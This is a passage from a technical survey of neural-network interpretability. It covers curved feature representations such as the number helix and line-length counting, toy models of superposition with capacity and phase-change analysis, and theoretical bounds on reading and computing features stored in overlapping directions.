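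The helix also appears when a model answers calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month is six months after August, it adds $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 into February. A model could in principle get the same answer by rotating the circle of months by half a turn.

Patching the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Patching from month questions into additions produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The circles involved had periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12. A circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

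Engels and colleagues used patching to show that later layers get the starting day or month from its circle. They didn't show how those layers do the addition, and their description of the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks now looks too strong.

### How a model knows when to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a curved representation from input to output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They studied how the model predicts line breaks, which it sometimes has to do because much of the text that models train on has a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

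By the second layer, the activation at each token encodes the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicts this count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$ after layer 1), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve that takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The curve keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish without the very long vectors that some counts would need on a straight line.

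**Comparing it with the line width.** The activation at each line-break token encodes the length of the line that has just ended, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads compare the two by rotating one curve against the other. A simplified version with one circle shows why this works. Put count $i$ at angle $i\varphi$ and width $k$ at angle $k\varphi$, and let the head rotate the count by a further $\varepsilon\varphi$. The dot product of the two vectors is then

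$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\varphi\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If both numbers lay along a single direction, their dot product would be proportional to $ik$ and would just keep growing along the line, with no peak near the end.

In the real model, the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths rises from about 0.25 in the residual stream to almost 1 inside such a head. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

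Near the output, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary through the sum of these representations can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

**Intervening.** One test prompt stopped 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50. The next word, "aluminum", would have brought the line to 51 characters, so the model predicted a line break. In three early layers, Gurnee and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions harmed the prediction of line breaks much more than the prediction of other tokens. By the grades introduced earlier, this representation is readable, identified and used.

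### Why related features end up close together

If features were independent, any overlap between their directions would only add noise, and the best arrangement would spread them out (the next section covers that case). Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that correlated features can benefit from overlap. They trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia into far fewer numbers, and then to rebuild the list. Its estimate for word $i$ is

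$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and $b_i$ is a learned constant. The sum over other words is the interference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Christmas" has $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 0.6$ and $b = -0.3$, and that its direction has a dot product of 0.35 with each of the directions for "December" and "carol". A passage with all three words gives an estimate for "Christmas" of $0.6 + 0.7 - 0.3 = 1.0$, the correct value. "Christmas" alone gives only 0.3, and "December" alone gives a negligible 0.05. The related words supply most of the evidence for "Christmas", and the negative constant $b$ suppresses false positives.

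The trained network did the same with "Beatles". It reconstructed the word badly in isolation, but the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, as they do in the word vectors described earlier.

The amount of structure depends on how many dimensions are available. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at 800 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sharing evidence among related words takes smaller weights than giving each word its own strong direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their artificial networks, which made correlated features perpendicular when there was enough space, placed them close together when there was less, and merged them when space was tightest.

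Co-occurrence doesn't explain every circle or map. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using data in which no pair of cities appeared twice. The network still learned a map, because the task requires coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they deleted only those two. The number helix may well be closer to this case than to the months, since addition requires the numbers' values. Both experiments show what can produce such shapes, but they used much simpler networks than a language model, so the cause in any particular transformer may differ.

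### What is left of the hypothesis

The strong form is false if "day of the week" or "number of characters so far" counts as one feature, because no single direction represents either.

A defender of the strong form could reply that "is Monday" and "is Tuesday" are separate features, each with its own direction, that happen to share a plane. This is true of the months in Prieto and colleagues' network, and it fits the seven states of Gupta and colleagues. Ten directions, each active over its own range of counts, can also closely reconstruct the line-length curve. But this account describes one simple operation, the rotation of a curve, as a complicated set of interactions between separate features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. And if every value of a variable can count as its own feature, the strong form rules out very little.

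Engels and colleagues offer a better repair, which gives each feature a small subspace instead of a single direction:

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the feature's subspace. Activations are still sums, and this version covers circles, helices and the six-dimensional curve. The known exceptions are less relevant to transformers. For example, Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers.

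None of this affects the weak form, which has support from many features in many models, but the weak form doesn't predict much about whether a new feature will be linear. Lee and colleagues include a result from GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which the relation between countries and their capitals is linear, but researchers found no linear representation for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often in text. Anyone who wants to steer or monitor a new concept still has to test whether it has a direction in that model and at that layer.

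## Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and even thousands of them may be too few for everything a language model represents. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models had information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A network that runs out of dimensions can leave out such rare features or give them directions that overlap with those of other features, which causes some errors. To find out when training produces overlap, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect every direction in it.

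### The toy model

The network takes a list $f$ of $d$ feature values, compresses it into $m$ numbers, and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$, so the first step is the sum $\sum_i f_i w_i$ from earlier sections. The second step takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, adds a learned constant $b_i$, and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the average squared error

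$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d} I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. In the artificial data, each feature is independently zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. (The network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia word lists has the same design, but its features are correlated.)

One early experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As $p$, the probability that a feature is active, fell, the network began to store extra features along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did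 so only when the data became very sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, they let each of the two features equal 1 with probability $p = 0.05$ and 0 otherwise.

One option is to store the first feature and always read the second as zero. This produces an error of 1 whenever the second feature is active, so the expected error is $p = 0.05$. Always guessing 0.05 for the second feature would lower the expected error only slightly, to 0.0475.

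The other option is to put the two features on opposite directions along the same line, with $W = [1, -1]$. The hidden value is then $h = f_1 - f_2$, and with $b = 0$ the network's estimates are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$:

| Active features | Probability | $h$ | Estimates of $f_1$, $f_2$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
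| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The expected error is $2p^2 = 0.005$, a tenth of the error from dropping a feature. The share of each feature's variance that the readout recovers is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{0.0025}{0.0475} \approx 0.95$$

A linear readout does much worse. Its best estimate of $f_1$ is $0.05 + h/2$, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active and $-0.45$ when only the second is. Its $R^2$ is exactly 0.5 however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a single ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

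### An abrupt change

Elhage and colleagues then varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. The results formed a map, which they call a phase diagram, with three regions. In one region the network dropped the second feature, in another it stored both features in the same dimension, and in the third it dropped the first feature and used the whole dimension for the second.

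The yes-or-no example shows where such boundaries come from. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, the expected losses are:

- $Ip$ for dropping the second feature,
- $p$ for dropping the first,
- $(1+I)p^2$ for sharing.

At $p = 0.05$, sharing has the lowest loss when $I$ is between 0.053 and 19. At $p = 0.3$, this range shrinks to between 0.43 and 2.3, and from $p = 0.5$ upwards sharing is never better than both alternatives. At a boundary, two solutions have equal loss but very different weights, for example $[1, 0]$ and $[1, -1]$, so a tiny change in importance can switch the best solution from one to the other. This jump is why Elhage and colleagues borrow the term "phase change" from physics.

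The three candidate solutions are a simplification. In a comment on the work, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out $b$. He found that some transitions are smooth, which explains a blurred area where the three regions of the trained networks meet. He also found a fourth outcome, which occurs when both features are important and usually active. Both weights are then close to 0.71, so the network outputs roughly the average of the two features for each.

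### Why sharing needs both sparsity and a nonlinearity

The expected loss can be sorted by the number of features that are active at once:

$$L = (1-p)^d L_0 + p(1-p)^{d-1}L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{d-2}L_2 + \dots$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the average errors over every possible set of $k$ active features. As $p$ approaches zero, the terms after $L_1$ become negligible, so the loss depends mostly on how well the network handles one active feature at a time.

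With a linear output, even one active feature causes errors, because it produces a false reading for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Making features rarer reduces the harm from these errors and the benefit of storing another feature in the same proportion, so overlap never gives the linear version a net benefit, however sparse the data.

The ReLU removes negative false readings. If two features have opposite directions, activating only one causes no error, so error first appears in $L_2$, the loss when two features are active. The benefit of storing the extra feature is proportional to $p$, the probability that a feature is active, while the added error is proportional to $p^2$. Sharing a dimension therefore lowers the total loss once features are rare enough.

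Other nonlinearities can also filter false readings. Cubing, for example, leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks a false reading of 0.3 to 0.027. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses networks that use such odd powers instead of the ReLU.

### Five features in two dimensions

A plane can hold five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction then has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and $-0.81$ with each of the other two. If only one feature is active, with value 1, and $b = 0$, the network correctly outputs 1 for that feature. The ReLU sets the two negative values to 0, but each neighbour still gets a false value of 0.31.

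A negative $b$ can remove these as well. With $b_i = -0.45$ and directions lengthened until $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 = 1.45$, the active feature gets $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$ and each neighbour gets $0.45 - 0.45 = 0$. But this also shrinks weaker values, so a feature with a value of 0.5 is read as only 0.28. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues got from training were a compromise, with slightly negative constants and directions somewhat longer than 1.

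Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove that this recipe works more generally for features that are either 0 or 1. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions and six are active. All the active features have readings above 6/7 and none of the inactive ones do, so setting $b_i = -6/7$ leaves only the active features.

**How little overlap is possible.** In the unit-length pentagon, the squared dot products of one direction with the other four add up to $2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 1.5$, which makes 7.5 for all five. No other arrangement of five unit-length directions in a plane has a lower total, because any $d$ such directions in $m$ dimensions satisfy

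$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

The proof uses the matrix $W^\top W$, which contains all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are all $d/m$. Its minimum is therefore $d^2/m$, and subtracting the diagonal's contribution of $d$ gives the bound. Arrangements that reach the bound are called tight frames, and they spread the directions evenly over all the dimensions.

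In a larger space, the squared dot products between features can add up to the same total while each is very small. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound on this total is 90,000, or 9 per feature, but a typical dot product can be as small as 0.03. The effect of this interference depends on sparsity. If each feature equals 1 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise 0, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.9, nearly as large as the signal. With a probability of 0.001, about ten features are active at a time and the standard deviation falls to about 0.09.

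**How much of a dimension each feature gets.** Elhage and colleagues measure this with a quantity that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes $j = i$. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap lowers it. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1+1.5) = 2/5$. The capacities of all the features add up to at most $m$, and in the pentagon they add up to 2.

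Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The capacities clustered at a few fractions, each matching a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
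| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve an old physics problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. A network with 30 dimensions combines many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the capacities in this toy model add up to $m$, the features must form tight frames in perpendicular subspaces.

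The shapes can also change suddenly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's features rarer, the other four features' directions first moved towards it. Beyond a certain point, the best solution became two pairs of opposite directions, and the network dropped the fifth feature.

### When active features cancel

Spreading directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee that a readout can separate the features. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have dot products of $-0.5$, so when one feature is active, the ReLU removes both false readings and recovers its value exactly. But the three directions add up to zero. If all three features are active with the same value, then

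$$h = w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$$

which is also the hidden vector when nothing is active. No readout can tell these two cases apart, because the information is already gone.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, assigning the three directions to red, green and blue. A dark red with the values $(1/3, 0, 0)$ has the same point as a salmon with the values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, because they differ by equal amounts of red, green and blue. If every colour mixes at most two of these three, each has its own point in the plane. Even then, the toy model's readout gives an equal mix of red and green at half its true strength, so recovering the values would need a different readout.

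### How importance divides the space

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total of $m$ dimensions divided among features. At the lowest loss, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this common rate until its capacity $C_i$ reaches 1. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less than that rate.

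They work this out for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ with fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on the kurtosis $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is 3 for a normal distribution and larger when most values are near zero and a few are extreme. If $\kappa > 3$, the best capacity is

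$$C_i = \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa - 3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa - 3}$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the capacities add up to $m$. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance is at least $\lambda$, and the network drops it below $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$.

Suppose a feature is usually zero but, with probability $p$, takes one of two equally likely opposite values. Its kurtosis is $1/p$. At $p = 0.05$, features share dimensions if their importance lies between about $0.11\lambda$ and $\lambda$. This range vanishes at $p = 1/3$. If features are active more often than that, each gets a whole dimension or none.

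### Which results depend on the set-up

The finding that rare features share dimensions has held up well. Several groups replicated the basic experiments, and the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues produces the same three outcomes even though it uses a different task and nonlinearity.

The exact boundaries are less general. In the two-feature example, sharing reduces the error tenfold at $p = 0.05$ if features are either 0 or 1. The original model's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an expected error of $p^2/3$ with sharing and $p/3$ without, a twentyfold reduction at the same $p$. When Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research repeated the experiments with other activation functions, the phase diagrams looked quite different.

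Even when all features are equally important, the network may store only some of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies this case in the toy model and distinguishes a partial phase, in which the network stores more than $m$ features but drops others, from a full phase, in which it stores all of them.

The geometric shapes are probably the least general result. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large, loosely ordered group instead of many small shapes, and correlated features form the clusters and circles described in the previous section. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their model.

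Incomplete training can also look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have had its own dimension. In the first run, when each feature was active 1% of the time, 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions because of too little training.

A bigger difference from language models is the loss. The toy model is trained to reconstruct every feature's value, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token, and its later layers may be able to use a feature without recovering its value accurately. The toy model shows that gradient descent can find overlapping codes and what favours them, but how many features a language model stores this way has to be measured in language models.

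### Sparse coding and word senses

The idea behind sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied in neuroscience in the 1990s, is older than the toy model. Given only a collection of vectors, sparse coding looks for a list of directions, usually more than there are dimensions, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them.

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to word vectors. It contains the earliest mention of superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of. Under a simplified model of how text is produced, Arora and colleagues prove that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is approximately an average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs.

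To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into invented words and trained new vectors for them. With up to 1,000 merged pairs, the vectors from GloVe, a common method, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted vectors. After they had merged about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77.

Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding to write each 300-dimensional word vector as a sum of at most five directions from a list of about 2,000. Of the five directions for "tie", one was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "equaliser", and a third to "wires" and "cables". The fifth was close to "soprano" and "baritone", which they count as a mistake.

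The vector for "tie" always contains all its senses in fixed proportions, whereas the toy model adds a direction only when its feature is active. The number of directions is an estimate, since nobody knew the true list in advance. Arora and colleagues settled on about 2,000 because repeated runs from different random starting points found largely the same directions, and they discarded about 100 that had no clear meaning.

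## Reading and computing with overlapping features

A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for exponentially many feature directions in superposition. But a model also has to read its features when several are active at once and compute new ones from them, and both take many more dimensions than the number of directions suggests.

### Counting directions

Take $d$ random directions, each a list of $m$ entries that are either $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. The dot product of two such directions is an average of $m$ random signs, which is usually close to zero. The probability that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. With about $d^2/2$ pairs, there must be some choice of directions that keeps every pair below $\mu$ as long as

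$$d < e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from this standard argument. For a realistic width of $m = 4{,}096$, the argument guarantees about 28,000 directions when the largest overlap is $\mu = 0.1$ and about $6\times10^{17}$ when it is $\mu = 0.2$.

The number of features a model can represent depends mostly on how much overlap it can tolerate. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated this tolerance for dozens of open models from the cosine similarities between their token vectors, using the mean plus two standard deviations as the cut-off between unrelated and related tokens. The cut-off was below 0.1 for some models and above 0.2 for others. It is a rule of thumb, and token vectors may be a poor guide to feature directions, so a feature count based on it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

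### Recovering several features at once

Suppose every active feature has a value of 1. A dot product with one feature's direction then picks up as much as $\mu$ from each other active feature, or up to $k\mu$ from $k$ of them. With $\mu = 0.1$ and 20 other active features, the interference can reach 2, twice the signal. To keep it within $\varepsilon$ in every case, $\mu$ must be at most $\varepsilon/k$, so the required width grows as $k^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$.

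A cleverer linear readout can't improve on this much. Garg and colleagues allow any fixed readout vector for each feature, whether or not it matches the feature's direction. The readout must recover every value to within $\varepsilon$ for every combination of up to $k$ active features with values between $-1$ and 1. For fixed $\varepsilon$, and $d$ large compared with $k^3$, they prove that the width must be at least of the order of

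$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac dk$$

The proof uses the table of dot products between readout vectors and feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $m$. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a table must have some sizeable off-diagonal entries if its rank is low. If $m$ is too small, this holds within every large group of features, so some readout vector must overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together causes an error larger than $\varepsilon$.

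Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound still holds for yes-or-no features when the reading adds a bias and a ReLU, because a ReLU can never reverse the order of two readings. The ReLU helped in the toy model because that model only had to keep its average error low, whereas this guarantee also covers the most damaging combinations.

Sparse optimisation avoids this limitation. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation $h$, this readout selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable directions, a classical result from compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery with a width of order $k\log(d/k)$. However, the readout requires all the directions as input and has to run a search, which a single matrix multiplication can't do.

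The table evaluates the growth terms for a million features with 20 active, using natural logarithms:

| What the width must allow | Growth term | $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ directions with a fixed limit on overlap | $\log d$ | 14 |
| Sparse optimisation, every combination | $k\log(d/k)$ | 216 |
| Linear readout, every combination (necessary) | $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ | 1,445 |
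| Linear readout, every combination (sufficient) | $k^2\log d$ | 5,526 |

These numbers leave out constants, which can be large, so they aren't actual widths. For example, with an allowed error of 0.5, the random-sign construction needs about 88,000 dimensions to guarantee what the last row describes.

A guarantee for every combination may also be more than a model needs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, draws the directions at random and considers a set of active features chosen without regard to them. The interference terms then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum typically grows as $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. Without other noise, a width of

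$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

keeps the probability of an error above $\varepsilon$ below $\delta$. For the same million features, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 3,060 dimensions, which many language models have. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar split for the ReLU readout. It can handle roughly $m/\log d$ active features if they are random, but only about $\sqrt m$ in the worst case.

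Real features are neither random nor chosen to cause errors. Interference between related features can help a model with a familiar combination, as in the network trained on Wikipedia word lists, but it may mislead the model about an unusual one, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". Assuming that features have random directions also slightly underestimates interference. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) took 40 matrices from published models and sparse autoencoders and calculated the interference left by the best linear readout of each. This interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random directions.

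### Computing new features with shared neurons

A layer that only preserved its features would be useless, since the point of a layer is to compute something new from them. The simplest example is an AND, such as "is in French and mentions a dog". If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, one neuron is enough:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The AND of two features equals 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair quickly requires too many neurons.

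Compressing the input doesn't solve this problem. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how wide an activation vector must be for a separate threshold unit to read each pairwise AND directly from it, when the features have random directions. For a million features with 20 active, the leading terms of their formulas give 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and how strictly errors are ruled out. With a vector this small, computing every AND still takes about 500 billion threshold units.

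Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer whose neurons are shared between ANDs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of $-1$, so that it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

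Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 neurons each connect to any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are then connected to both "French" and "dog". If three features are active in total, the expected readings for "French and dog" are:

| Active features | Correct value | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|
| French, dog and one other | 1 | 1.1 |
| French and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
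| Three others | 0 | 0.03 |

The errors come from other active features that happen to share these neurons. They stay small because few features are active and averaging over 100 neurons evens out random variation. A threshold of 0.5 would usually give the right answer, so 10,000 neurons could handle all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, if each input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of $\log d$ for a fixed $k$ and a fixed error. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must first separate them approximately, and the number of neurons grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

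The theorem has little bearing on networks of practical size. The proof uses the eighth power of the logarithm, and Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 d)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features. The result also covers only sparse yes-or-no features and requires readouts designed with knowledge of the weights. Although the half a million ANDs in the example are available to the next layer, it can't use them all separately, because each of its neurons can take only one weighted sum of them.

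When such layers are chained, small errors in one layer grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with correction layers, which move readings back towards 0 or 1. For a long calculation with $d$ yes-or-no values at each step and a fixed limit on how many are active, their proof sketch gives a width of roughly $d^{2/3}$, with errors on a negligible fraction of inputs.

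They also prove that sufficiently wide layers with completely random weights make all the pairwise ANDs readable. The readout adds the activations of neurons on which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. A probe for "French and dog" can therefore succeed even if training didn't select for that AND.

### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound by counting tasks. One of their examples is a network that has to rearrange $d$ yes-or-no features into any order we choose. There are $d!$ possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the parameters. With $B$ bits of parameters there are only $2^B$ settings, so

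$$B \ge \log_2 (d!) \approx d\log_2 d - 1.44\,d$$

For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. If they must all fit into one $n \times n$ weight matrix with 8 bits per weight, the layer needs at least 1,520 neurons. The order of growth stays the same if the network is allowed to make mistakes on a limited fraction of inputs. A similar argument covers networks that must compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs.

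With a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ output features in tasks like these, although they could store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes any list of $d'$ ANDs without error, using about $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ neurons, if only a few inputs are active.

The bound applies to a network that can be set up for any task in the family, and individual tasks can need much smaller networks. For example, leaving all the features in their original order takes almost no information to specify. Hänni and colleagues' layer uses fewer neurons than the bound would suggest for that many ANDs, but it doesn't contradict the bound because "all pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to store a list of pairs. How far the bound limits a language model depends on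 how arbitrary the functions it has to learn are, which nobody has measured.

### What training finds

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to compute with shared neurons. It had 100 inputs $x_i$, mostly zero and otherwise between $-1$ and 1, and was meant to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each with only 50 neurons. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues already suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

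Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network placed its inputs on 100 fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, the columns of a matrix $W_E$, and read its outputs along the same directions. Its target was $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, with the residual stream supposed to supply the $x$. But random directions overlap slightly, so the stream supplied $W_E^\top W_E\,x$ instead, and the neurons had to make up the difference:

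$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

The matrix $M$ adds a little of every other input to each target. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term, its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. When they replaced $M$ with random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries until they reached about 0.03, the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. They couldn't fully explain how the network used the mixing, but the original result no longer looks like evidence that 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLUs.

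Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing term and changed the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three studies.) With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. A small example shows why. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features have a total squared error of 1, while errors of 0.75 on both have a total of 1.13, so the loss is lower when the network gives up on one feature. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so the loss is lower when the features share the error. The network spread its errors evenly with every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

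The solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature has large positive weights to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron serves between 10 and 12 features. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the hidden values produced by one feature and moved them to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest. They also rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three numbers, and its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Ignoring half the features gives a loss 28 times as high. Sharing neurons also produces false signals on inactive features. Shrinking the outputs reduces these signals, so the outputs are about 19% too small.

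This is good evidence that training can find a shared code, at least in one small network. Borobia and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of the loss extends beyond one network size. They trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks, with layers of up to 400 neurons. Linear recovery was bound to fail for some feature once the number of active features passed a limit. As the layers got wider, this limit rose from 4.5 to 10.5 when the loss used the fourth power of the error, but fell to 1 when it used squared error.

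But squared error doesn't always prevent sharing. Elhage and colleagues used it to train a network to compute absolute values. According to Shi and colleagues, several neurons in that network jointly computed each output. When one neuron caused a false positive signal, another cancelled it, and a ReLU on the output removed any negative remainder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has no ReLU on its outputs, which may explain why it needed a different loss.

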